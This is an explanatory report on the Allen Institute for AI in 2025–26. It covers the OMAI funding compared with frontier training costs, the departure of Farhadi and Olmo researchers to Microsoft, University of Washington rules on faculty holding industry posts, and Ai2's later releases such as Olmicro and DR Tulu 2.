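Ai2 expected to release the first major OMAI model about 18 months into the project, in early 2027. At the briefing covered by SiliconANGLE's *NSF and Nvidia partner develop fully open AI models* (2025), Smith said he expected customisation to be important, especially in fields such as science, and that Ai2 did not believe a single general model could suit everyone. He did not present the OMAI model as a rival to ChatGPT.

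### Could a nonprofit pay for the largest models?

Bill Hilf, a former chief executive of Vulcan, chairs Ai2's board. When Farhadi resigned, GeekWire asked Hilf why Farhadi could not pursue his research at Ai2. Hilf answered that it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". He said for-profit companies were spending billions of dollars a year on computing, and the board had to consider whether trying to keep pace was the best use of philanthropic money.

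The claim that Ai2 could not afford to compete at the largest scale is easy to test. A separate claim is that competing would be a poor use of donations even if Ai2 could afford it.

OMAI's $152 million over five years is $30.4 million a year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, cost $490 million to train. Companies also run experiments, generate data and train models that they never release. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about $5 billion of computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training of released models. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on computing and infrastructure, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

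| Cost | Amount | Years of OMAI funding |
|---|---|---|
| Training the larger Olmo 3 model (2025) | $2.75 million | 0.09 |
| All of Ai2's expenses (2024) | $145 million | 4.8 |
| Training Grok 4 (2025) | $490 million | 16 |
| OpenAI's research computing (2024) | $5 billion | 164 |
| Anthropic's computing and infrastructure (one quarter of 2026) | Nearly $10 billion | About 330 |

The last figure includes running models for customers, which Ai2 would not need to do on the same scale. Even without that figure, the gap is very large. Grok 4 alone cost more than three times the OMAI award, and OpenAI spent more on research computing in 2024 than the $3.1 billion FFST had in total.

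The comparison between Grok 4 and Olmo 3 does not depend on different assumptions about prices. Epoch AI put Grok 4's training at 246 million hours on an H100 chip, which works out at $1.99 an hour. Ai2 used $2 an hour for Olmo 3, which took

1,024 chips × 56 days × 24 hours ≈ 1.38 million chip-hours

Grok 4 therefore took about 179 times as many. At the same price, the full $152 million would rent 76 million chip-hours, enough to run about 1,700 H100s continuously for five years. Microsoft had used about 15,000 H100s for MAI-1-preview alone. OMAI's newer chips are faster, but not by enough to change the conclusion.

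A fixed budget also covers a smaller share of the cost of training a frontier model each year. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Falling computing prices offset only part of this growth. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's data to show that the cost of the most expensive known training run rose about tenfold between GPT-4 in 2023 and July 2026. These figures may be too low for 2026, since developers publish less about their newest models.

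Hilf was therefore right that Ai2 could not compete at the largest scale with the money it had. Its nonprofit status, which he also mentioned, was a real obstacle. A charity cannot raise billions by selling shares to investors, the way OpenAI did through its for-profit arm, and Ai2 relied on contributions for 99% of its revenue.

It is harder to say whether extreme-scale models would be a poor use of donations. A fully open frontier model would let outsiders study abilities that smaller models don't have, and no company was offering one. But a single training run would cost $490 million. The model would have to be worth more than three years of everything else Ai2 did, and the board could reasonably decide that it was not.

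### What $30 million a year could buy

Hilf said Ai2 would continue to develop Olmo.

OMAI's budget is large enough for this. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) estimates that, in some cases, 82% of the computing in a training effort goes on exploratory work rather than the final model. If Ai2 spent all $30.4 million a year on computing and used 82% of it for experiments, it would have

0.18 × $30.4 million ≈ $5.5 million

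left for final training. That would pay for two models like the larger Olmo 3 every year, or for about one like DeepSeek V3, whose final training cost an estimated $5.6 million. DeepSeek V3 was among the best open-weight models when it came out in December 2024, though it would be far behind the frontier in 2026. Some of OMAI's money has to go to the partner universities, training courses and running costs, so the real number of models would be lower.

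Smaller models also improve as methods do. According to Ai2, the 8-billion-parameter version of Molmo 2 beat the original 72-billion-parameter Molmo on key benchmarks little more than a year after the first release. A laboratory that follows the frontier can also save money by skipping many of the failed experiments. Epoch AI points out that a competitor who learns what works could reproduce a frontier developer's results for a fraction of the original cost. Ai2 publishes its own experiments, which lets others save money in the same way.

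In 2022, Peter Lee, a Microsoft executive on Ai2's board, told GeekWire that Ai2 thought scale alone was unlikely to lead to general AI. He placed Ai2 and OpenAI almost at "opposite ends of a philosophical spectrum" and thought it important for people to pursue both approaches. Ai2 began work on Olmo the following year. Its researchers then became experts in the methods that benefit most from more computing power, which gave them a strong reason to want more of it.

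Hilf's argument is therefore better as an explanation of Farhadi's resignation than as a guide to what Ai2 should do next. A researcher who wants to know what happens at full scale has to work somewhere with enough chips, but an institute can do useful work at a hundredth of the frontier's scale.

### From the resignation to the Microsoft announcement

Farhadi and Hilf had discussed the transition for about six months before it became public, so their talks began in about September 2025, a month after the OMAI award and FFST's launch. In the OMAI announcement, Farhadi had called fully open AI "not just a preference" but "a necessity".

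Ai2 told its staff on the morning of Thursday 12 March 2026 that Farhadi was leaving, and his last day was the next day. He also gave up his seat on the board. Peter Clark, who had been at Ai2 since it was founded, became interim chief executive, a job he had held after Etzioni left in 2022. According to Hilf, Farhadi wanted to make sure the 2026 programmes had their funding before he stepped down.

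Hilf told GeekWire that the board wanted a successor with scientific depth, experience managing a nonprofit and a passion for open science. He admitted that few people have all three. Farhadi said Ai2 was entering its next phase "from a position of real strength", but did not say where he was going.

On 23 March, GeekWire reported that Farhadi was going to Microsoft with Hajishirzi, Krishna and Lebrecht. He confirmed it the next day on LinkedIn, writing that the job went "beyond what a frontier lab can do alone" and would let him explore what was possible "when AI is built from within a frontier ecosystem". The last phrase is vague, but he may have meant the chance to develop models together with the products that use them, since Microsoft has its own cloud, chips and office software as well as a model team.

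In a LinkedIn post, Suleyman praised Farhadi for leading Ai2 to release more than 100 models in a single year, a reference to the 111 it released in 2024. He called Hajishirzi one of the most cited researchers in natural language processing and credited Lebrecht with expanding Ai2's operations. He said the group would help Microsoft pursue "humanist superintelligence".

Farhadi joined as a corporate vice president reporting directly to Suleyman, according to a Business Insider report cited in Windows Report's *Microsoft Expands Copilot Team With Key Hire*. Clark thanked those leaving and said that a "broad, experienced team" would continue the work with NSF and Nvidia.

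Microsoft already had links to Ai2 and its main funder. Lee was still on Ai2's board in early 2025, and Steve Ballmer, Microsoft's former chief executive, served on FFST's board until March 2026. No public evidence connects either of them to the hiring.

### The Olmo researchers follow

In May, *Microsoft adds more former Ai2 researchers, bolstering its Superintelligence team* (Bishop, 2026) reported that six more people had moved: Luca Soldaini, Kyle Lo, Dirk Groeneveld, Pete Walsh, Matt Jordan and Jake Poznanski. Finbarr Timbers followed in June, bringing the known total to eleven.

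| Person | Work at Ai2 | Move became public |
|---|---|---|
| Ali Farhadi | Chief executive | March |
| Sophie Lebrecht | Chief operating officer | March |
| Hanna Hajishirzi | Co-leader of Olmo | March |
| Ranjay Krishna | Leader of Molmo | March |
| Luca Soldaini | A technical leader of Olmo 3; training data and base model | May |
| Kyle Lo | A technical leader of Olmo 3; training data and base model | May |
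| Dirk Groeneveld | First author of the paper on the original Olmo | May |
| Pete Walsh | First author listed on the Olmo 2 report | May |
| Matt Jordan | Training data for Olmo | May |
| Jake Poznanski | First author of the paper on olmOCR, which turns PDFs into text | May |
| Finbarr Timbers | Reinforcement learning software for Olmo 3 | June |

The first ten moves were publicly confirmed. Farhadi and Suleyman announced the four in March. A Microsoft spokesperson confirmed to GeekWire that the six in May were on the Superintelligence team, and Ai2 confirmed that they had left the institute.

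Ai2's spokesperson called these "a small number of departures", and the ten people were about 5% of its staff of 200. But they included three of the five technical leaders listed in the Olmo 3 report (Hajishirzi, Lo and Soldaini). The other two leaders had worked on post-training, while most of the researchers in the table had worked on earlier stages, from collecting the text to running the pretraining. Ai2 therefore lost much of its experience in making a language model from scratch, the experience Microsoft needed most if it wanted to stop relying on OpenAI.

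Microsoft could get this expertise by hiring the researchers, without buying a company. When it hired Suleyman and his colleagues in 2024, it also paid Inflection AI for its intellectual property. Ai2 had already published its models, data and code for anyone to use, so the researchers' experience was the main thing not already available to Microsoft.

### How well do the explanations fit?

Hilf gave the most direct account of Farhadi's motives, saying that Farhadi wanted to do research at the frontier of large-scale AI. Farhadi's own post is consistent with this. The reported change at FFST would have given him another reason to leave. If the foundation was going to favour applications, Ai2 was becoming less likely to train much larger models, even though its researchers had just shown what they could do with small ones.

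This second explanation has some limits. Ai2 had money for all its programmes in 2026, and OMAI was due to support open models until 2030, so nobody was about to lose the chance to work on Olmo. But OMAI's $30.4 million a year was only about a fifth of Ai2's 2024 expenses, and much of it was for machines, so a research leader planning for 2027 could reasonably worry about paying the people who would use them.

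Much less is known about why the others left. The May report does not quote any of the six researchers on their reasons, and GeekWire's sources spoke about the departures in general. Some may have wanted more chips, and some may have wanted to keep working with Hajishirzi and Farhadi. Lebrecht had already followed Farhadi from Xnor.ai to Apple and then to Ai2.

Pay may also have mattered, though nobody mentioned it publicly. Ai2 paid well for a nonprofit. Its filings on ProPublica show that Farhadi received $2.1 million and Lebrecht $890,000 in 2024, and that Hajishirzi received $633,000 in 2023. Microsoft has not disclosed what it offered them. Large technology companies can offer shares on top of salary, which Ai2 could not, and by then they were paying some AI researchers far more than any of these sums.

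### Earlier departures

People had been leaving Ai2 for industry for years, and the institute had encouraged some of them. Allen wanted it to produce companies as well as research. Its start-up incubator, which began with outside entrepreneurs and a few of Ai2's own researchers, had created 15 companies by early 2022. According to GeekWire, Ai2 typically received a 9% stake in each and hoped the stakes would eventually bring in significant revenue. It gets no such stake when a researcher goes straight to Microsoft.

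The founders of Vercept, a Seattle start-up that made software for operating a computer on the user's behalf, included several well-known people who had worked at Ai2: Etzioni, Kiana Ehsani, Luca Weihs, and Matt Deitke and Ross Girshick, who both co-wrote the Molmo paper. Anthropic bought the company in February 2026, a month before Farhadi resigned. Microsoft hired its own group of Ai2 researchers within a few weeks of that purchase.

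Deitke had left Vercept by then. Meta hired him in 2025 for its own superintelligence group, and press reports put his pay at about $250 million over four years, or more than $60 million a year. That is about twice what OMAI provides annually for the entire project.

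## From March 2026: Working for Microsoft while staying on the University of Washington faculty

Farhadi, Hajishirzi and Krishna worked for both the University of Washington and Ai2 before March 2026, and now work for the university and Microsoft. Because Ai2 published nearly all its work, a professor could often do the same research for both employers. But Microsoft keeps its strongest models closed, and the university has stricter rules for professors who take senior jobs in companies.

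### What is public about the three posts

Farhadi was still a professor in August 2026, according to GeekWire. Hajishirzi's home page lists adjunct posts in linguistics and in electrical and computer engineering besides her Allen School professorship. Krishna is an assistant professor, normally the rank before tenure in the United States, and tenure depends heavily on published research. Work on closed models may therefore do less for Krishna's university career than Molmo did.

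The University of Washington scheduled all three to teach in 2025–26. Of the three, only Krishna appears in its tentative schedule for 2026–27. The table also includes Noah Smith, who stayed at Ai2, for comparison.

| Professor | Courses in 2025–26 | Courses in 2026–27 |
|---|---|---|
| Farhadi | Deep Learning (winter) | None |
| Hajishirzi | Artificial Intelligence, for professional master's students (autumn) | None |
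| Krishna | Deep Learning (spring) | Deep Learning; Computer Vision and Deep Learning, for a certificate |
| Smith | Natural Language Processing (winter); a tentative project course (spring) | None |

The gaps for Farhadi and Hajishirzi might mean they are on leave, but Smith has the same gap and did not go to Microsoft. Professors also miss a year of teaching for sabbaticals or other duties, and the school may still change the schedule. Krishna's two courses are better evidence, and suggest he is not on full leave all year. None of the three appears among the instructors of doctoral courses for 2026–27 in the University of Washington's *Coursework*.

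Farhadi had taught before while running a large organisation. *Lecture 1* (Farhadi and Pratt, 2026) introduced the winter course on deep learning on 6 January, when Farhadi was still Ai2's chief executive.

Neither Microsoft nor the university has disclosed how the three divide their time, whether any of them is part-time or on leave, or how much each employer pays them. There is also no public count of the doctoral students they supervise, and the website of Hajishirzi's laboratory, H2Lab, does not list its current students.

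### Limits on outside work

The University of Washington's *Outside Professional Work Policy* lets full-time faculty do paid consulting for up to 13 days per academic quarter, or about one day a week. They need advance approval, and the work must not interfere with their teaching or research grants.

The number of days a University of Washington professor can spend on paid outside work each year depends on the type of appointment, according to the university's *Outside Professional Work for Compensation (Form 1460)*. A full-time professor with a 12-month appointment gets 52 days. One with a nine-month appointment gets 39 days during the academic year and 65 in the summer. Those 65 days make 13 five-day weeks, enough to spend the whole summer at a company. But the total of 104 days is less than half of the roughly 235 days a year that a full-time job takes after holidays. Working more days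 generally requires a leave of absence or some other arrangement with the professor's school.

The policy is stricter about "deeper" involvement with a company, which includes managing staff, taking part in day-to-day operations, and having a key, continuing role in the company's scientific or technical work. The university should not approve any of these for full-time faculty. A professor who wants to do such work and stay at the university must normally reduce the university appointment to match. For example, someone who spends four days a week at a company and one at the university would need an appointment of about 20%.

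Farhadi leads a team at Microsoft, so his job counts as deeper involvement. Hajishirzi and Krishna probably have key technical roles, given their work at Ai2, although Microsoft has not described their jobs in detail. If the university followed its normal rule, all three now have reduced appointments or are on leave. The policy gives supervisors some discretion, so the university may have made an exception. Even on unpaid leave, the three would need approval for deeper involvement.

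The university requires a new form for each outside organisation every year, and the year starts on 1 July, so the three would have needed approval for their first months at Microsoft and again for 2026–27. The head of the school and the dean sign the form before the university's Office of Research reviews it, and cases of deeper involvement also go to the director of compliance. The applicant must disclose the time commitment, pay, any shares in the company and the expected benefit to the university. A professor with deeper involvement must also submit a summary of the past year's activities by 15 November.

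These documents could answer most of the open questions about the three appointments. The university keeps them but releases confidential information from them only if the law requires it.

Financial conflicts of interest in research fall under a separate disclosure system, which covers annual payments above $5,000 from an outside organisation. A senior researcher's salary at Microsoft would exceed that amount almost immediately. Faculty members paid above the threshold must make this disclosure as well as get approval to work for the company.

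### The state ethics law

Professors at the university are state employees, and Washington's Ethics in Public Service Act bars them from using their positions for private gain. It also sets conditions for outside consulting. For example, a professor may not consult under a grant or contract that he or she created, or help a company in a transaction with the university if he or she has taken part in it.

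However, the state lets universities replace parts of the act with their own procedures. Under the Washington State Legislature's *RCW 42.52.220 Universities and state board for community and technical colleges* (2023), a professor who follows the approved procedures counts as complying with those parts of the act. The university can therefore approve work that fails one of the usual conditions if it finds the work consistent with university and public interests.

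Professors must get approval before they do consulting work, and filing the form late does not meet the requirement. The state's executive ethics board enforces the procedures. The state's lawyers will not defend a professor against claims over consulting work, and the state cannot cover the resulting costs.

### A student whose adviser trains closed models

Suppose a doctoral student is developing a better way to filter web pages for training language models. Her adviser now spends most of the week at Microsoft, working on the same problem with the company's confidential data and methods. How the student did her work mainly determines who owns her method and whether she can publish it. The table applies the rules in the University of Washington's *Inventions, Discoveries, and Copyright*, except in the last row, where the internship contract would normally apply.

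| How the student did the work | Who owns an invention | Can she publish? |
|---|---|---|
| As a paid research assistant on a federal grant | Generally the university | Yes, perhaps after a delay for a patent application |
| On a university project that Microsoft sponsors | Generally the university, but the sponsorship contract may change this | Yes, with a similar delay |
| Alone, with only the resources that ordinary courses provide | The student | Yes |
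| As an intern at Microsoft | Normally Microsoft | Only if Microsoft agrees |

The first row could apply to any of Hajishirzi's students who work on OMAI, which NSF partly funds. A student paid from that grant could work on fully open models while her adviser trained closed ones elsewhere.

If Microsoft offered to sponsor the student's project, her adviser would both work for the sponsor and supervise the research it was paying for. The state's conditions on consulting are meant to prevent this kind of overlap, though the university could still approve the arrangement. It would be sensible for another professor to negotiate the contract and help decide what the student works on. When the university reviews an adviser's outside job, it must also check that the job will not distort the direction of students' work.

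The university's policy is to undertake research only when the results can be published. It may delay a thesis for a limited time while it considers a patent, but it may not withhold one indefinitely to protect a company's secrets. The student can take an internship at Microsoft, but basing her thesis on that work would be risky unless the company agreed in advance to let her publish the results. She normally keeps the copyright in her papers and thesis, although a sponsor's contract can limit her rights.

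The hardest question of ownership arises in an ordinary weekly meeting, when a student shows her adviser an unpublished program that filters pages well and the adviser wants to use it at Microsoft the next day. If she wrote it as a research assistant and it has commercial value, the university probably owns it, and the adviser is not allowed to transfer it to the company. If she wrote it alone with ordinary course resources, she owns it, and the adviser needs her permission. Once she publishes the method, Microsoft can generally use it like anyone else, unless a patent covers it.

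But she might only mention that removing short pages helps with maths. The university distinguishes between a professor's "general expertise", which is free to share, and technology or other intellectual property, which may not be. Its technology transfer office, CoMotion, advises on how to tell them apart. Much of what people know about training language models consists of small practical lessons like the one about short pages, and it would be very hard to prove which job a lesson came from.

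Information can also fail to reach the student. Her adviser may know from confidential experiments at Microsoft that her approach stops working in larger models, but may not be free to tell her. She could then spend months pursuing that approach. The university's rules protect her right to publish and her ownership of her work, but they cannot make the adviser reveal a company's results.

### Earlier dual posts in Seattle

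Farhadi had combined university and outside jobs for most of his career. In 2019 he was simultaneously an associate professor, a senior research manager at Ai2 and "Chief Xnor Officer" of his start-up, according to the University of Illinois' *Ali Farhadi*. He also seems to have kept his professorship while he worked at Apple, since MIT Technology Review's *Ali Farhadi* describes him as a professor at the Allen School since 2012, without a break.

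The closest precedent for the Microsoft appointments is Luke Zettlemoyer's at Facebook. Zettlemoyer, who studies language models at the Allen School, kept his university post when he joined Facebook's new AI laboratory in Seattle in 2018. That year, Facebook announced similar arrangements with professors at Carnegie Mellon, Oxford and Berkeley. Several of its researchers already had university posts, including its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, at New York University.

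Zettlemoyer has worked for both the University of Washington and Meta for about eight years. The university's page *Luke Zettlemoyer* describes him as a professor and a research director at Meta who has taught advanced AI courses for more than ten years. He has also continued to supervise doctoral students. His university home page lists one who graduated in 2023 and became an assistant professor at the University of Chicago, and another who graduated in 2024 and went to Meta.

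His recent teaching load looks light. The 2025–26 course schedule doesn't list him, and the 2026–27 schedule lists him for one certificate course. The schedules are similar for the three new Microsoft employees, but they don't establish that the second job is the reason for the light load.

### Arguments for and against

Facebook made the fullest case for dual posts in its 2018 announcement. It said professors could keep teaching, advising students and publishing regularly, as many professors of medicine, law and business do alongside outside work. It also said students would gain collaborators and enough computing power for large experiments. Facebook promised to support doctoral students and to give millions of dollars to the universities it had hired from, so professors could spend less time raising money.

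The company had an interest in making this case because it wanted to hire the professors, but some of the benefits are real. A university laboratory cannot afford many experiments like those Ai2 ran for Olmo, let alone Microsoft's. A professor who has experience training large models can also teach the subject better than one who has only read about it. And if the professor would otherwise resign, a part-time professor may be better for students than none.

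The university recognises such benefits in its policy on outside work, but it also sets out the main arguments against such work. Involvement with a company can create conflicts of interest, restrict the free exchange of information and compete with a professor's primary commitment to the university. Professors are not teaching or meeting students on the days they spend at Microsoft. If the university reduces a professor's appointment, it can use the saved salary to pay someone else to teach a course, but replacing a doctoral student's adviser halfway through a thesis is harder.

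Facebook's argument also depended on open publication, which the company called essential to progress in AI. A paper that a professor there wrote with a student would count as work for both employers, as Self-Instruct did for Hajishirzi and Smith. At Microsoft, the professors can probably share less of their work with students, and time spent on closed models takes more away from their university research than the same time at Ai2 did.

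The effect on students will probably differ among the three. Farhadi manages the whole team, so he has the least time for his own research. Krishna is still due to teach and needs publications for tenure, so he has the strongest reasons to keep an active university laboratory. Hajishirzi's students may be in the most difficult position, because her university research and her work for Microsoft are both about how to train language models.

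## March to December 2026: What Ai2 kept, lost and released

After the first group left for Microsoft in March 2026, Ai2 still had most of its roughly 200 staff, a $152 million computing project and money for all its 2026 programmes. Over the next few months, however, it lost most of the people who had led the work on Olmo. By early December it had released small language models, research and web agents, and models for robots, but no successor to the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.

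### Who runs Ai2 and Olmo

Peter Clark became interim chief executive in March, and GeekWire reported that the board was starting a search for a permanent one. AI Engineer's profile *Allen Institute for AI (Ai2); Interconnects.ai*, which includes figures from August 2026, still lists him as interim. Ai2 does not seem to have announced a permanent chief executive by early December. The search for Etzioni's replacement took nearly a year, so nine months is not unusual.

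Noah Smith still leads OMAI, and Iz Beltagy is the Olmo team's research lead. Beltagy, a member of the original team, had left Ai2 and come back. Ai2 gave him the title in May, less than two months after Hajishirzi's move became public.

Of the five technical leaders of Olmo 3, Hajishirzi, Kyle Lo and Luca Soldaini went to Microsoft, and Nathan Lambert left to work on his own. Only Pradeep Dasigi seems to have stayed. He co-authored DR Tulu 2, which Ai2 released in December.

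Lambert had joined Ai2 in October 2023 and led much of its post-training work, including Tülu 3. He explained his departure in *Farewell Ai2*, published in his newsletter, Interconnects, after the spring of 2026. He wrote that "it was clear that some changes were coming" after Olmo 3, and that he never got another big post-training project started. He wanted a fresh start and planned to keep working on open models, although he had come close to taking a job in industry.

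Lambert's account is useful because he was neither defending Ai2's management nor explaining a move to Microsoft. He wrote that Ai2 was going through a "rebuild" and had "plenty of resources" for important research, which doesn't suggest it was in financial trouble. But he also urged his colleagues to stay as ambitious as possible and wrote that fully open post-training methods were about as far behind the companies' as they had ever been.

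Some of that gap dates from before the departures. Lambert admitted that the team had been too slow to react to reasoning models, even though it had done similar work for Tülu 3. It had also hoped to release Olmo 3 by June or July 2025 but released it in November, partly because it took the chance to train a larger model.

### The new cluster and the dispute over Olmo

The OMAI computing cluster came online on 7 May, which GeekWire called the project's first big milestone. The cluster uses Nvidia's B300 chips and supports both large training runs and smaller experiments. In its announcement, Ai2 did not say how many chips the cluster has, and stressed sharing results over "raw scale".

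Beltagy said the team planned to work on new model architectures, natively multimodal models, reinforcement learning and "scaled pretraining". A natively multimodal model learns from text and images together from the start, whereas Molmo joined an image encoder to a finished language model. Ai2 said its language and multimodal work was converging, so its next large model may be quite different from Olmo 3 and may have a different name.

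In June, Lucas Beyer, a computer vision researcher, asked whether Ai2 would still train Olmo from scratch, and Kyle Wiggers of Ai2's communications team replied. Training from scratch means starting with random parameters and doing all the pretraining, instead of adapting another developer's model. If Ai2 built the next version of Olmo on Alibaba's Qwen, outsiders could study what Ai2 had added but not the trillions of tokens Alibaba had trained Qwen on, and Olmo would no longer be fully open.

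Ai2's later releases are better evidence than what either man could say in June. Ai2 published four of them between 30 November and 3 December, in a series called Beyond the Model. It argued that its earlier open releases had let outside researchers find gaps in a model's medical knowledge, trace the origins of its reasoning and detect reused human writing. It intended the new releases to make more such research possible.

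### Olmicro

Olmicro, the first release in the series, consists of five base models with 275 million, 450 million, 810 million, 1.4 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. Ai2 trained them all from scratch with the same methods, so researchers can study how a model's abilities change with size.

According to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, researchers had asked for models they could study on modest hardware. Many had been using Pythia, a similar set of models from 2023, but the largest Pythia does no better than guessing on MMLU and can handle only 2,048 tokens at a time, compared with about 64,000 for the Olmicro models.

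Like Olmo 3, each Olmicro model went through pretraining, mid-training and long-context training. The table compares the smallest and largest Olmicro models with the largest Olmo 3 model. The operation counts are estimates that assume six operations per parameter per token, and the memory figures assume two bytes per parameter.

| | Smallest Olmicro | Largest Olmicro | Largest Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
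| Parameters | 275 million | 2.7 billion | 32 billion |
| Training tokens | 0.62 trillion | 5.27 trillion | 5.8 trillion |
| Operations | 1.0 × 10²¹ | 8.5 × 10²² | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Chips for pretraining | 8 B300s | 128 B300s | Up to 1,024 H100s |
| Pretraining time | About a day | About a week | About 45 days |
| Memory for the parameters | 0.55 GB | 5.4 GB | 64 GB |

The largest Olmicro was trained on nearly as many tokens as Olmo 3, but training it took only about a thirteenth of the computation because it is much smaller. Its parameters fit on an ordinary gaming graphics card, while Olmo 3's would need a data-centre chip or several smaller chips.

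Olmicro also saves memory on long texts. Its design comes from Olmo Hybrid, but only one layer in five uses attention, instead of one in four. The vectors it stores for earlier tokens therefore take up a fifth of the space they would if every layer used full attention.

The models also omit positional encodings, the extra signals that most language models use to track where each token is in the text. Attention alone does not track word order, so it would process "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" in much the same way. Recurrent layers process tokens in order, so they can supply this information instead.

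Ai2 published 1,707 checkpoints, which are copies of the models saved during training, usually every 1,000 steps. Researchers can use them for experiments that are impossible with only the final weights. For example, if a researcher finds that a model cannot add three-digit numbers at step 50,000 but can at step 60,000, she can test the checkpoints in between to see when the ability appeared, then look at the training data from that period. She can also restart from step 50,000 with different data to see whether the model still learns to add.

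Ai2 compared Olmicro with 37 other open base models on the tests it had developed for Olmo 3, which cover multiple-choice questions, reading, maths and code. The largest Olmicro model averaged 56.5. Hugging Face's 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 averaged 56.7 but was trained on 11.2 trillion tokens, more than twice as many. Among the models whose training computation Ai2 could estimate, only Falcon-H1 did better with a similar amount. These are good results for such small models, although Ai2 chose the tests.

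The smallest Olmicro averaged 27.4. A trend line that Ai2 fitted to the four smaller models predicted the largest model's score to within 0.3 points. Researchers could therefore test an idea on small models and predict fairly well how it would work on one a little larger. But the trend cannot continue for long, because the average rose by about nine points for each doubling in size and at that rate would pass 100 before the models reached 90 billion parameters. Ai2 also gave the larger models more data, so the trend does not isolate the effect of size.

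### DR Tulu 2

Ai2 released DR Tulu 2, a research agent with 4 billion parameters, on 1 December. Given a question, it searches the web, reads the results and searches again until it can write an answer. Ai2 trained it with reinforcement learning alone, starting from Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B.

Agents like this are expensive to train because developers usually pay a search company for each search, and one attempt at a question can take more than 100. A full training run can take about 10 million. Ai2 paid about $5,000 in search fees for each training run of the original DR Tulu. Search companies also limit how many requests they accept per second, so beyond a certain point adding more chips does not speed up training.

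Chen, Faria and colleagues, in *DR Tulu 2*, avoided most of these searches by building a small imitation of the web:

1. They choose a collection of documents, such as companies' financial filings, and as few as 100 starting points, such as company names or real users' queries.
2. A research agent explores the collection from each starting point. It uses what it finds to write a question and a way to check the answer.
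3. Software predicts which searches another agent would make to answer the question. It downloads relevant web pages once and adds them to the collection.
4. During training, the new agent searches only this stored collection and earns a reward when its answer passes the check.

Agents trained on the same questions did worse with a fixed collection such as Wikipedia than with the extra web pages. On the real web, an agent looking for an airline's fuel costs in 2024 will find articles about other airlines and years, and it has to learn to ignore them.

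Chen and colleagues built three of these environments, for general web search, finance and science, and compared training in them with training on the live web. The accuracy figures come from tests on the live web.

| | Live web | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Search fees | $4,548 | $17.52 |
| Time spent waiting for searches, per attempt | 186 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| Accuracy after training | 35.4% | 38.2% |

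The model's accuracy before training was 27.5%, so training in simulation worked at least as well as training on the live web. Agents trained with a worse search tool also searched more persistently and were more accurate on the live web than agents trained with a better one, presumably because they had learned to try again when a search failed.

DR Tulu 2 averaged 49.3 on ten benchmarks, against 39.6 for the best earlier open research agent. It beat an agent based on Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super by more than eight points. Nemotron has 30 times as many parameters as DR Tulu 2 (120 billion), but only three times as many active for each token (12 billion). DR Tulu 2 came within a point of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B, which has nearly 100 times as many total parameters.

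This result is impressive, but it covers one kind of task, and the agent started with the general abilities Alibaba had already trained into Qwen. Ai2 published everything it added, including the simulated environments, but DR Tulu 2 is less open than Olmo or Olmicro because it is built on Qwen.

### MolmoWeb 2 and Molmo 3

The other two releases in the series belong to the Molmo family, which Krishna led until he left for Microsoft. In *Introducing MolmoWeb 2*, Wiggers (2026) described agents that use a web browser by looking at the same pages and controls a person sees, in three sizes from 4 billion to 27 billion parameters. The largest is about the size of Olmo 3, but Ai2 probably did not pretrain it. The tags on Local Model Watch's *Ai2のMolmoWeb2-9B* (2026), a Japanese blog post about the middle size, include Qwen3.5.

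Molmo 3 comes in versions with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. It can estimate how far away an object is, work out which way a surface faces and find the same point in pictures taken from different angles. A robot needs these abilities to pick things up. In Ai2's tests, the larger version beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 13 categories and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B in all 13, according to 智东西's *8B模型，11项视觉能力超GPT-6 Astra，化身看猫神器* (2026), a Chinese news report. GPT-6 Astra is a much larger general model, and a comparison centred on spatial tasks favours a model built for them.

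*Molmo 3* (Wiggers, 2026) promised open weights, data and code. A day after the release, Ai2 had not yet made the training code available but planned to add it.

### Has Ai2 stopped training large general models?

Olmo Hybrid, with 7 billion parameters, is the largest language model that Ai2 is known to have trained from scratch and released since Olmo 3.1 in December 2025. It came out in March 2026, so the work was finished before or around the time of the departures. The largest such model from the following months is Olmicro, less than a tenth the size of Olmo 3. Ai2's *Molmo3* page on Hugging Face lists 28 collections of models and data newer than Olmo Hybrid. None is called Olmo 4, although it is hard to tell from names such as EMO and OlmPool what those collections contain.

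Ai2 built Tülu 3 on Meta's Llama and the largest original Molmo on Qwen while it was also training Olmo from scratch. It meant only the Olmo line to be entirely its own work, so DR Tulu 2 is not further evidence of a retreat.

The absence of Olmo 4 is also weak evidence of a slowdown. The second generation of Olmo began nine months after the first, and Olmo 3 followed a year later, so a fourth generation would only just be late by December 2026. Ai2 had also expected its first major OMAI model in early 2027, and a large model still in training would not appear in a list of releases.

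Ai2 probably has enough chips for one. Pretraining the largest Olmicro took about 8.2 × 10²² operations and occupied 128 B300s for a week. At the same speed, those chips could do the computation for another Olmo 3 in

(1.1 × 10²⁴) ÷ (8.2 × 10²²) ≈ 13 weeks

This estimate leaves out the experiments, which can take several times as much computing as the final run, and a larger model might run less efficiently. But it is well within a five-year project's resources.

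It is harder to tell whether Ai2 still has the people for larger training runs. Olmicro shows that the remaining staff can run every stage of base-model training, and because it takes only a week to pretrain, they could easily have started it after the departures. But it used an existing design, and a run on 128 chips has fewer crashes and other failures than one on 1,024. Dirk Groeneveld and Pete Walsh, who had experience with the larger runs, are now at Microsoft.

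The answer to Beyer's question is therefore yes for small models and not yet known for large ones. Beltagy's mention of scaled pretraining suggests that Ai2 had not given up on large models as of May. If the main OMAI model arrives in 2027 and is also small, or starts from another developer's weights, there will be much stronger evidence that Ai2 has changed direction.

### Robotics

Robotics has taken up a growing share of Ai2's releases. In May, Ai2 released MolmoAct 2, a model for controlling robots, along with a dataset for two-armed robots. MolmoMotion predicts where objects will move, and Ai2's *Newsletter archive* lists it under July. ToyBlocks, for robot learning, followed in November.

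Ai2's work on robot models was not simply a reaction to losing the Olmo researchers. The institute had published a set of robot models called MolmoBot by about the time of Olmo Hybrid, and it released MolmoAct 2 six weeks after the Microsoft news, too soon to have started it afterwards.

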